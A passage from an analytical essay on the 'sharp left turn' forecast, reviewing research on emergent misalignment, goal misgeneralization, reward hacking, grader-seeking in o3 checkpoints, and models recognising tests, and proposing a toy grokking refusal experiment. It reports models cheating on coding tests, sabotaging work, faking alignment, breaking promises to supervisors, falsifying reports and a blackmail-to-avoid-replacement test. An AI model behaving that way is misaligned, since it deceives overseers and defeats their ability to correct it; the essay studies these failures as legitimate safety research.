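A finer test of the same two generations shows a less extreme change. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on security challenges of four grades. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the elite challenges. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI, calls this a sharp increase, which seems fair. But GPT-5.6 Sol was already solving roughly one in six challenges below the elite grade, so its score of zero on Zero Energy understated its ability. The grades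 are also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.

All-or-nothing results can hide progress as well as exaggerate it. Both Astra models have perfect records on Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra typically took 42.6 hours and $429 to get in, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168. That reduction in the attacker's time might matter a great deal to someone defending a network.

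Skeptics can fairly say that none of this requires a new kind of learning. Broad ability grew at a fast but fairly steady pace, and success came suddenly because the task was difficult and had many parts. On this view, better tests would have given people warning. Garriga-Alonso's expectation that no single new model will gain a decisive advantage has held up so far. The two models at the top of Epoch AI's index come from different companies. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on real tasks from its work.

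Proponents can reply that the warning didn't come in time. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to withstand the models for much longer. AISI employs specialists to anticipate such advances. The index was rising smoothly, but nobody could use it to predict when models would breach a particular network. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which it hadn't observed in its earlier simulated networks. This behaviour is closer to the general problem-solving that proponents worry about than a higher score on familiar exercises would be.

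The skeptics are probably right about the cause, because a steady trend and a long chain of steps can account for most of the apparent jumps. But this explanation is less reassuring about claim 3. To prepare for a specific danger, people need to know early that a model will become capable of it. Smooth growth helps them predict this only if they have measured the right components and know how those combine, and so far they have often been surprised.

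### What a relevant discontinuity would look like

A sudden leap in hacking or mathematics alone would be weak evidence for the sharp left turn, because claim 1 is about many new domains. Stronger evidence would be a single release that was much better than earlier models at many unrelated kinds of work, including some that its developers hadn't trained it on. The arrival of reasoning models comes closest, but most of the measured gains were in programming and mathematics, where companies had concentrated their training.

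The gain would also have to be large compared with the earlier trend. It can be measured in years of progress at the previous rate. Fable 5.2 was about half a year ahead by the rough calculation above. A release that brought five years of progress at once would gain 70 points on the index, more than the 44 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Fable 5.2. Any exact cutoff is arbitrary, but a gain that large would be very hard to dismiss.

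Finally, the jump would still have to appear on a finer metric, such as one that gives credit for completed steps or accounts for time and cost. But an ability index has no natural unit, so someone who can rescale it after seeing the results can make almost any jump disappear, or create one. Skeptics and proponents would therefore need to agree on the measure before the release.

An ordinary grokking experiment can meet only the requirement about finer metrics. It involves one task, so it can't show breadth, and it has no earlier generations of models to calculate a trend from. To study breadth on a small scale, an experimenter could train one network on many tasks that share some component and check whether performance on all of them improves at once when that component forms.

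## What experiments on larger models show about alignment as abilities spread

Game-playing agents and language models have goals or rules of conduct, unlike a network that does modular arithmetic, and researchers can observe what happens to those goals or rules in new situations. Such experiments are the main alternative to grokking experiments as evidence about claim 2, that alignment techniques which used to work will fail as abilities generalize.

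### Skill that carries over without the goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play simple video games using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens those that earned a reward. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

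They call this goal misgeneralization. It occurs when an agent earns little of the intended reward in the new environment, but its behavior there looks more like pursuing some goal than like the output of a mechanism without one. An agent that gets stuck or falls into a pit has also failed, but through a lack of ability, which is usually less dangerous.

The same thing happened in other games. An agent that had learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests and trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

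This is a clear small-scale case of what proponents predict, but the training levels explain a lot of it. The obstacles varied between levels, so the agent had to learn a general way past them, but the coin was always in the same position, so nothing in training distinguished "get the coin" from "go right". When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. Skeptics can fairly say that a little variety fixed the problem, though proponents can answer that the researchers knew which ambiguity to remove because they had created it.

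The agents are also a small piece of evidence against Millidge's view that judging is easier than doing. Each agent had one part that chose actions and another, the critic, that estimated how much reward to expect. In CoinRun, the critic also learned a wrong goal, different from the one the acting part learned.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, explain why greater ability might make this worse. If an agent plans by predicting the results of its actions and then scoring them, better predictions will make it more competent, but biased scoring will direct that competence at the wrong goal. Better training may help. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training for the best average score with training to limit the agent's worst shortfall from the best possible score in any level. In theory, only the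 first method allows the failure. In simple grid-world experiments, existing versions of the second method resisted the failure better, though they didn't always find the ideal solution.

None of these agents became good at anything outside its own game. They are also closer in size to the networks in toy experiments than to frontier models.

### Narrow training that changes a model broadly

Fine-tuning a language model, which means giving a finished model extra training on a particular set of examples, can change how it behaves on unrelated topics. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained security holes, with no warning about them. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. Fine-tuning on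 secure code didn't do this. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

OpenAI researchers soon found emergent misalignment in other settings. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and the bad advice in each subject produced the effect. A model trained on bad car advice suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. The researchers also produced the effect in the reasoning model o3-mini through reinforcement learning, by giving higher scores to wrong answers. A score carries very little information, so they suspect that the training activated something already in the model.

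Researchers found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made the ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehavior in fine-tuned versions. In some cases, researchers could tell from the pattern that training was going wrong before the model's answers showed it. The pattern could therefore serve as a progress measure for misalignment, and unlike the measures in Nanda's arithmetic network, it works in a large commercial model.

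Emergent misalignment doesn't clearly favor either side. Proponents of the sharp left turn can say that the model's good behavior was shallow, since a few thousand examples of bad code undid it. But the bad behavior spread because the model treats many kinds of bad conduct as related, and it may well treat good conduct the same way. If so, training on a limited set of good examples could improve a model's behavior in general, which would support people who expect alignment by default. Wang and colleagues found some evidence for this. After training on only 200 harmless examples, a model misaligned by insecure code no longer showed misalignment in their tests.

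Later work makes that recovery look less complete. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The model could pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a question contained cues from the code training. Mixing good and bad examples had a similar result. When 20 percent of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4 percent of answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3 percent when the researchers told the model to format its answer as Python code.

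A weaker version of the effect appeared with recipes. GPT-4o was trained on a set of recipes in which 20 percent were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were safe. It gave no misaligned answers to a prompt about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned a fishing trip instead. This is close to what proponents worry about, because a developer who ran the standard tests would have concluded that the repair had worked. However, the bad behavior still came from bad examples, and the questions that brought it back resembled those examples.

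### Whether alignment fails late or suddenly

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested Betley and colleagues' comparison of emergent misalignment to grokking in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models on both insecure and secure code, twice each. To measure misalignment, they had the models complete 240 unfinished sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed that sentence with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, and with a threat to shoot the person after training on insecure code.

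Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and a Qwen model (235 billion), became misaligned in both runs. Three others became misaligned in one run. In these seven runs, the models had learned an average of 93 percent of the coding task by the last checkpoint (saved copy) that still looked aligned. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, alignment hardly changed for 8 steps and then fell sharply.

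The order of events is a bit like grokking, since the model learns the narrow task first and something much broader follows. But a grokking network memorizes its examples and generalizes only after thousands of repetitions, while these models saw each of their 5,400 examples once, in about 40 steps of training. "Still looked aligned" means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference from the model trained on secure code, so a small change could have started earlier.

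When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned, on average after only 38.6 percent of the task. Bad medical advice is much closer than code to what the sentences test, so the models had to generalize less. The late onset with code seems to depend on the training data rather than being a general property of how alignment fails.

Larger models were more susceptible to misalignment, with a correlation of 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medical advice. Proponents can take some encouragement from this, though size isn't the same as breadth of ability, and the result for code depends mostly on a few models with more than 200 billion weights. Skeptics can point out that in five of the seven runs with code, stopping training early would have avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90 percent of the skill.

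The strongest claim of a sudden change came from Edward Turner and colleagues in 2025. They produced emergent misalignment in a small language model by training a tiny add-on to its weights, and they reported a phase change, meaning a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behavior. Researchers can look for such a transition by tracking the direction in which the add-on's weights move, comparing their position at one step with their positions five steps earlier and five steps later. The comparison gives −1 if the weights are moving in a straight line and +1 if they have completely reversed, so a spike marks a sharp turn.

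Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated this with Qwen2.5-14B, a model with about 14 billion weights, using risky financial advice as the training data. The model became misaligned, and they saw a spike near step 200, but the spike didn't coincide with the change in behavior. When they trained the model on good advice and then on bad advice again, the curve oscillated without any clear relation to how the model behaved.

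Rao and colleagues also nearly misread one of their results, which shows how delicate these experiments are. At first, about 40 good examples seemed to cure the model and make it immune to further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again.

This evidence comes from one model and mostly one dataset, so it doesn't refute the phase change, but other results also suggest a more gradual process. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared training loss with behavior in several models of 14 to 32 billion weights. In most cases, misalignment grew fairly steadily as the loss on the bad examples fell. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a version of a model that had learned the bad advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere,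 and found no convincing case.

Scoring is a problem here, as it is for emergent abilities. Rao and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if another AI model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. On that test, a model whose typical alignment score falls gradually from 40 to 20 will seem to change suddenly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the measured rate of misalignment changed substantially when researchers gave the same answers to a different judge or moved the cutoff. It would therefore be premature to treat emergent misalignment as proof that alignment can collapse in a phase change.

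### Cheating that spreads to other behavior

In the experiments on insecure code and bad advice, researchers picked the examples of bad behavior. Anthropic's study of reward hacking, published in November 2025 by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, is closer to ordinary development. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating. For example, a model asked to write a program might make it exit before the tests run, so that no test fails.

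Anthropic told models about possible cheats, in a prompt or in specially written documents, and then trained them by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from its own production training. The models learned to cheat. On unrelated tests, they then cooperated with malicious people, sabotaged work and pretended to be aligned, although nobody had trained them to do those things.

This is probably better evidence for proponents than the insecure-code result, because developers do train models on programming tasks where the models can cheat. But the researchers used tasks where cheating was possible, supplied the knowledge of how to cheat, and let training reward it. They also found three remedies: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, so that it didn't learn to see itself as a cheat. Dubiński and colleagues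 later found that the third remedy can leave conditional misalignment, though less of it when the model learned from its own answers or from examples that included reasoning.

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly because they don't have the weights of Anthropic's models or the details of its training. Attempts with other models have had mixed results. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a reproduction by AISI on open models with 7 to 120 billion weights, in which cheating appeared more consistently than misalignment. The paper's own experiment, which used only reinforcement learning, produced cheating without the worst behavior.

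*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to prevent the damage in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers first trained it on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as compatible with good character. They then gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The model still became misaligned. Evidently, a model can learn a statement about what cheating means without that statement determining how its own cheating generalizes.

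### How alignment changes while ability grows

Most of these studies compare a model before and after bad training. Following a model while its developers train it to be more capable is a more useful way to find out whether alignment lags as ability grows. Two OpenAI projects did this, and their results at first seem to conflict.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compared three copies of a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose to behave well, another on the same number about AI systems that choose to behave badly, and the third on neither. All three then received the same training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

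The documents had the expected effect on answers to multiple-choice questions about similar stories. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on documents about good AI systems mostly scored about the same as the one trained on documents about bad ones, and on one test it scored worse. When the models acted as agents, for example on programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, the three copies' averages didn't differ significantly.

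Proponents can cite this as an example of an alignment technique that hardly generalized beyond its training material. The example is weak because stories about other AI systems are an indirect way to teach a model how to behave. Skeptics can cite the rise in alignment scores on six of the seven conversational tests as reinforcement learning progressed in the same experiment, though the developers were training only for ability. If alignment naturally lagged behind ability, one would expect at least some of those scores to fall. The one score that did not rise was on a test of whether the model would blackmail someone who planned to replace it.

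*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines why a model behaves well. During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's work. A model that does what its developers want will behave identically to one that does whatever the grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The coin and the right-hand end of the level created the same ambiguity.

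To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues took checkpoints from an ability-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They trained two copies of a checkpoint on invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, when keeping the promise interfered with finishing the task.

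| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early stage and multiplied them by about 68 at the late stage. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar change.

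The researchers also used four checkpoints to measure the grader's influence on choices with no moral content, such as whether the model wrote single or double quotation marks in its code. Averaged over 14 tests, that influence trended upward during training. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and the results were mixed on the other two. When the researchers set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the balance changed comparatively little, so the later model wasn't simply better at absorbing documents.

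This is the most relevant result for claim 2, because nobody set out to teach o3 to put the grader ahead of its developers. It also fits Yudkowsky and Soares's point that training can't distinguish between two aims that earn the same reward. But the change looks like a trend over the run, not a sharp turn. When the late model believed the grader would reward honesty, it broke its promise less often than the early one. Skeptics could say the model had become easier to direct, provided developers reward the right things.

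The main limit is that the experiment used a single training run of one family of models. These checkpoints also had not gone through the safety training that released models receive. The invented documents had side effects too, since at the early stage both sets made the model break its promise much less often than before.

The two OpenAI projects may not conflict. A model that gets better at predicting what a grader will reward will probably also do better on alignment tests, because the right answers are usually easy to guess. Its scores could then rise while its good behavior depends more and more on what it predicts will be rewarded. This is only a possible explanation, because nobody has tested for both effects in the same model. But while it remains possible, rising scores can't settle the dispute, and Soares said in advance that he expected them.

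### The leap that is missing

None of these experiments involved the broad leap in ability that the forecast describes. The CoinRun agents only played CoinRun, and fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it behave worse without making it more capable. In most of the studies, researchers produced the bad behavior by training on it or rewarding it. The o3 run comes closer, since the model was becoming more capable and nobody intended the side effect, but the abilities it gained were the ones its developers were training.

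These experiments can therefore show that alignment is sometimes shallow, and that it can fail in ways a developer would miss. They provide much less evidence about whether broader abilities cause the failure. A forum draft, *Does the Friendliness of Current LLMs Depend on Poor Generalization?*, suggests a more direct test. Its author suspects that language models may be friendly partly because they generalize poorly and need long training for each new skill. Researchers could take models that generalize to different degrees, give them the same alignment training and check whether it works less well on those that generalize better. They would first need a good measure of generalization, and much of the relevant training is secret. The study would also cost far more than a grokking experiment.

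### Models that suspect a test

The main weakness of tests on large models is that a model may detect signs that it is being tested and behave well because of them. It may then behave differently when those signs are absent.

Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem. When their prompt described a conflict between users and the grader, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and wrote the code that users would prefer. Another model recognized the grader's stated preference as a trap. This is one reason the researchers taught the models about the grader through training documents instead. They aren't sure this will keep working, because a more capable model might notice that the belief was implanted.

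In one transcript, chosen as an illustration, the late o3 checkpoint considered whether it was being tested for honesty. It decided that the grader would probably just run the program's tests, so it made the promise and broke it. Reading a model's reasoning doesn't solve the problem, because models don't always write such thoughts down. In about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader, though the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, so reading the reasoning may become a less reliable check.

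When a model suspects it is being tested, this mostly weakens the evidence that skeptics rely on. A model that cheats despite the suspicion has still cheated, although it may have been playing along with what looked like fiction. But if it behaves well, it may be doing so only because it suspects a test. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that they didn't control for this in their study of midtraining, so the documents about AI alignment could have made their models better at recognizing a test without making them better aligned.

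Toy networks can't think about their situation, so they don't have this problem. This makes their results less relevant to proponents of the sharp left turn, but also easier to interpret.

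## Which results of a grokking experiment each side could accept

A grokking experiment could give both sides evidence on the narrow question of whether a restriction that a network learns alongside a skill generalizes as far as the skill does. It probably couldn't change either side's view of the sharp left turn much, because neither has much reason to think that small networks succeed or fail for the same reasons as frontier models. What people have said about changing their minds is mostly consistent with this.

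### What people have said would change their minds

In his 2022 essay, Soares said that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AI passing thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. A full superintelligence that never took the turn would also convince him, but he thought it would come too late to matter. He wrote that an AI's good answers to moral questions would not persuade him, partly so that he could point back to the essay when people later cited such answers against him.

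Soares admits that this position is inconvenient. He thinks most of the evidence that could give advance warning is already available, so he expects current skeptics to stay skeptical until it is too late.

He doesn't mention grokking there, so any account of what it could contribute is an inference. No single result from a toy network amounts to a technical understanding of intelligence. A theory might come closer if it let researchers predict which restrictions a network will generalize, and if those predictions held in small networks and then in large ones. Grokking experiments can't show what happens at the thresholds he has in mind, because a network that only adds numbers doesn't pass any of them.

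Pope's requests are more practical. Jeffares and van der Schaar quote his worry that the "extremely simplified domains" of most grokking studies will give biased results. He would rather researchers studied grokking in richer settings and tested which of several general rules a network picks.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, ran a test of roughly this kind, though not on grokking. They trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. Each valid training string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, properly nested, and each invalid one met neither condition. A network could therefore classify every string correctly by either counting brackets or checking the nesting. All the networks reached at least 99 percent accuracy on new strings of the same sort. The researchers then tested them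 on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, on which the two rules disagree.

Most of the networks clearly followed one rule or the other. A few judged the new strings by their first bracket alone, although they couldn't have done that on the ordinary strings, where it often gives the wrong answer. Li and colleagues suspect that these networks learned the shortcut early and then learned to suppress it, but only on strings like those in training. A proponent of the sharp left turn would find that interesting, because a shortcut with no visible effect on ordinary behavior controlled what the networks did in a new situation.

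Brackets are still a very simplified domain, but the researchers found a similar split between two rules in 79 models that turned English statements into questions, which is nearer to what Pope asked for. He hasn't linked such a result to the sharp left turn, though, so it might not change his mind about that.

### A hypothetical experiment

In a hypothetical experiment, a small network learns to add on the 113-hour clock that Nanda used, which has 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network is trained to output an extra symbol that means "refuse" when the first number is one of 11 forbidden numbers, and the sum otherwise. The forbidden numbers account for 1,243 pairs, a little under 10 percent of the total.

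The experimenter trains the network on a random 30 percent of all pairs, about 3,830. Roughly 370 of these are forbidden pairs, which require a refusal. The other 870 or so forbidden pairs are used for testing. During training, the network sees each forbidden first number about 34 times, but never in the pairs used for testing.

Once the network can add pairs it hasn't seen, the refusal could have gone one of three ways:

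- **It generalizes.** The network refuses on the 870 new forbidden pairs as well as on the old ones.
- **It holds only on trained pairs.** The network refuses on the 370 pairs it practiced and gives the sum on the others.
- **It disappears.** The network gives the sum even on the pairs where training taught it to refuse.

The closest real experiment used wrong answers in place of refusals. In *To grok or not to grok* (2023), Doshi, Das and colleagues trained small networks on modular addition after replacing some of the training answers with random ones. In one set of runs, they trained the networks on half of the addition table, with 35 percent of those answers wrong. Without weight decay, the networks added new pairs correctly and also reproduced the wrong answers from training. With enough weight decay, they gave the correct sum even for pairs that had only a wrong answer in training.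 With intermediate amounts, they still reproduced some of the wrong answers.

The order of events in the runs with weight decay is a bit like the forecast. The network first grokked, scoring close to 100 percent on both the training and test sets. Then it lost the exceptions, and its training accuracy suddenly dropped to roughly the share of answers that were true, which is 65 percent if 35 percent are false. So a network can keep an exception when it first learns a general skill and lose it later, which an experimenter who stopped right after grokking would miss.

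Like the false entries in the original grokking experiments, these random answers have no pattern that could generalize, but a refusal tied to 11 particular numbers follows a rule that a network can learn.

### How each side could read the outcomes

If the refusal generalizes, skeptics can say that a limit generalized as far as the skill under ordinary training, with no special effort to protect it. Proponents will answer that the limit was very simple and under no pressure, and theirs is the stronger argument. A failure would be surprising, because the network only has to learn 11 symbols to refuse correctly, and no training example contradicts them.

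The timing could still be informative. With such an easy rule, the refusal would probably generalize well before the sum. If the refusal generalized later, the network would be able to add the forbidden pairs for part of training, and would do so. That would be a small, temporary version of claim 2, that alignment techniques stop working as abilities generalize. The experimenter should therefore record both scores throughout training, not only at the end.

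If the network refuses only the forbidden pairs it was trained on, the result is closer to what proponents predict. The network would have refused every forbidden pair in training, so a developer checking that record would have thought the limit was in place. Skeptics can blame a shortage of examples and cite CoinRun, where moving the coin in 2 percent of the levels mostly stopped the agent from running to the right.

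The natural next step is to add examples of forbidden pairs to the training data. If the network trained on three quarters of the forbidden pairs and still failed on new ones, the skeptics' easy fix would have failed, and they ought to concede part of their case. If the problem went away, proponents could still fairly argue that developers of real systems don't know which examples are missing, but the experiment wouldn't support that argument.

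A refusal that disappears even on trained pairs is probably weaker evidence for the forecast than one that holds only on trained pairs, although it looks the most alarming. The general skill would have overridden the limit while training was still penalizing the network for doing so, much as Soares says that restrictions get "steamrolled". But in the runs by Doshi and colleagues, the exceptions disappeared because of weight decay, which the experimenters had added and could turn down. Their disappearance also showed up in the training score, where any developer would see it, whereas Soares expects the measures of alignment to look good right up to the turn.

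The experimenter could also check whether a network that refuses correctly still computes the forbidden sum internally. It may well. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks to add on the same 113-hour clock with up to 80 percent of the training answers wrong. The networks trained on the most wrong answers did badly on new pairs. But when the researchers kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron, these networks added almost perfectly, which showed that they had learned the rule and the memorized errors were masking it.

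Finding that a network still computes a sum it refuses to give would interest people who study networks, but it shouldn't change anyone's mind in this debate. Proponents might take it as a sign that the limit is only a thin layer over the ability. But skeptics never claimed that a limit removes the knowledge, since a person who keeps a secret still knows it.

### Whether the experimenter decides the result

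An obvious and largely correct objection to all of this is that the experimenter settles the outcome while designing the experiment. In an extreme case, the network's design alone determines the result. Liu and Lu point out that a network that uses the same first-layer weights for both numbers can't distinguish 5 + 60 from 60 + 5. Such a network could not learn to refuse when 5 comes first and add when it comes second, however long it trained.

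Less extreme choices also change the results. *To grok or not to grok* got opposite results from the same data by changing the weight decay. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that the learning rule, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes, affects whether a network groks modular addition and how many neurons the final method uses. In the bracket experiment, single-layer networks never learned the nesting rule. Weight decay made two-layer networks more likely to learn it and three-layer networks less likely, and the random starting point also mattered.

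The choice of restriction probably matters most. An experimenter can forbid about the same number of pairs in very different ways:

| When the network should refuse | Forbidden pairs | What it has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| The first number is one of 11 | 1,243 | 11 symbols |
| The sum is one of 11 | 1,243 | To add, then check the answer |
| The product, on the same clock, is one of 11 numbers other than 0 | 1,232 | To multiply, which nothing else in training requires |
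| The pair is on a random list | 1,243 | Each pair separately |

The restriction on first numbers should generalize almost regardless of how large models behave, and the random list can't, because no rule connects its pairs. Someone could therefore choose between them to get a reassuring or an alarming result. The restrictions on sums and products are more useful, because it isn't obvious what will happen. A refusal that depends on the sum can hardly generalize before the network can add, so the two abilities would have to arrive together. A refusal that depends on the product requires separate arithmetic, which is about as complicated as the addition and appears in only a tenth of the examples.

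How often a restriction appears in the training data can affect the result, just as its simplicity can. Nanda argues that general methods win because memorizing takes more weight with every example. If so, a rare restriction takes little weight to memorize. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) tested this account by taking networks that had already generalized and training them further on a small part of the data. Many lost the general method, which the paper calls ungrokking. Some of them ended up at about 70 percent test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, while a network trained from scratch needed around 2,000 to reach that accuracy. The paper concludes that the idea of a single critical amount of data is too simple, because the starting weights and the course of training also matter.

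This suggests a variation closer to real AI development, in which the experimenter first trains a network with many refusals and then continues with very few, as when a company follows safety training with a long period of training for ability. If the network ended up refusing only in cases it had memorized, but could still solve new addition problems, proponents would have a much better example than if refusals had been rare from the start.

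Another variation would add a new skill. *Grokking Can Be Steered* measures how quickly a network that has learned addition learns subtraction. An experimenter could likewise teach subtraction to a network that refuses when the first number is one of 11 values, leave those values out of the subtraction training, and then ask the network to subtract from them. The training data would fit both "always refuse on these numbers" and "refuse to add them". This still isn't the broad spread of abilities in claim 1, but the network would have gained an ability that the examples of the restriction didn't cover.

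In a toy network, the skill and the limit are both outputs that reduce the loss. If the experimenter varied the restriction until the two were equally simple, equally frequent and equally important to the loss, training would not favor either one. Any lag would come from a difference that the experimenter had introduced. The experiment therefore can't show that limits generalize worse because they are limits, which may disappoint both sides, but it can show how much simpler or more common a skill has to be before a limit falls behind. Whether real limits fall behind in this way depends on how frontier models learn and on what people want from them.

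### Predictions published in advance

Even so, a map of this kind would be more useful than one striking run, as long as nobody could reinterpret the map afterwards. Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend preregistration for research on grokking and similar puzzles, which means publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before running the experiment. They also want researchers with competing explanations to work harder to reconcile them.

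Grokking research has already made some successful predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of work on the internals of networks, notes that the account of grokking based on competing methods predicted ungrokking before anyone had confirmed it. The account also predicted semi-grokking, in which a network with a borderline amount of data generalizes late and only partly. These predictions are a reason to trust it more than a theory that only explained grokking after the fact.

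For the refusal experiment, each side would have to give a probability for each outcome under every combination of restriction, frequency and weight decay. They would also have to agree on how many of the new forbidden pairs the network must refuse for its refusal to count as generalizing, perhaps 95 percent, and on how long to keep training after it groks. Without an agreed stopping point, one side could end the run before the exceptions vanished and the other could wait until they did.

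The two sides should also agree on the number of runs. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) studied a network with about 12,000 weights and never relied on a single run to report grokking. Repeating the runs with different random starting points overturned three conclusions that had looked convincing after one run. The bracket experiment trained fifteen networks with each combination of settings, which seems like a reasonable minimum.

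The predictions could also cover what happens inside the network. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues looked at how their networks processed ordinary strings and could usually tell which rule a network would follow on the unusual ones. Some internal patterns that predicted the nesting rule turned out to work against it when the researchers tested their effect, so a pattern can be a reliable sign without being the cause. If researchers could tell from the 370 practiced refusals whether a network would refuse on the other 870, they would have a warning before the failure, which would bear on claim 3, that people can't intervene in time.

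### How far a result should move anyone

Suppose that both sides accept the experiment's design and the restriction fails. How much more a skeptic should then believe in the sharp left turn depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable this result is if the threat is real than if it isn't. Someone who gives the threat a 10 percent chance starts with odds of 1 to 9 and multiplies them by the ratio.

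Let b be the transfer probability, the chance that what governs the toy result also governs frontier models. If it does, say that the alarming result has a probability of 0.8 if the threat is real and 0.2 if it isn't. If nothing transfers, the result has a probability of 0.5 either way. Then:

likelihood ratio = (0.8b + 0.5(1 − b)) / (0.2b + 0.5(1 − b))

The figures of 0.8 and 0.2 are illustrative, and they probably overstate how informative the experiment would be. The table also shows a proponent who starts at 90 percent and sees the opposite result, in which the restriction holds.

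| Transfer probability | Likelihood ratio | A 10% belief after an alarming result | A 90% belief after a reassuring result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.06 | 10.6% | 89.4% |
| 0.2 | 1.27 | 12.4% | 87.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.86 | 17.1% | 82.9% |
| 1 | 4 | 30.8% | 69.2% |

The experiment is barely worth citing if the transfer probability is 5 percent. At 50 percent, it raises a skeptic's credence from 10 percent to about 17 percent, a noticeable change but still far from agreement.

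A better toy experiment wouldn't help much. If toy results transfer, a perfect experiment would give the alarming result exactly when the threat is real. But with a 5 percent chance of transfer, the likelihood ratio would still be only 1.11, and an alarming result would raise a 10 percent belief in the threat to 10.9 percent. Repeating the experiment a hundred times would make people surer of what the design produces, but it wouldn't change the transfer probability.

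The same formula covers the objection about the designer. If the experimenter chooses a restriction so simple that it generalizes whether or not the threat is real, the two probabilities, previously 0.8 and 0.2, become equal. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the result shouldn't change anyone's mind, even if toy results transfer perfectly.

People will choose different values of b. A proponent who thinks restrictions fail because a system reasons its way around them should choose a low value, since toy networks can't do that. Pope should also choose a low value, because he regards grokking as a product of poor training. Someone who thinks restrictions fail because of how any network generalizes could reasonably choose a higher one. The formula also assumes that b is the same whether or not the threat is real, which the first proponent would deny.

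Evidence about whether toy results hold in larger networks matters more than another toy result. Researchers could test the same family of restrictions in networks of increasing size, up to real language models, and publish the small networks' results as predictions for the larger ones. If those predictions did clearly better than guessing, every toy result already published would become stronger evidence. If they did no better, both sides would have a good reason to stop citing toy results.

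### An earlier search for tests that both sides accept

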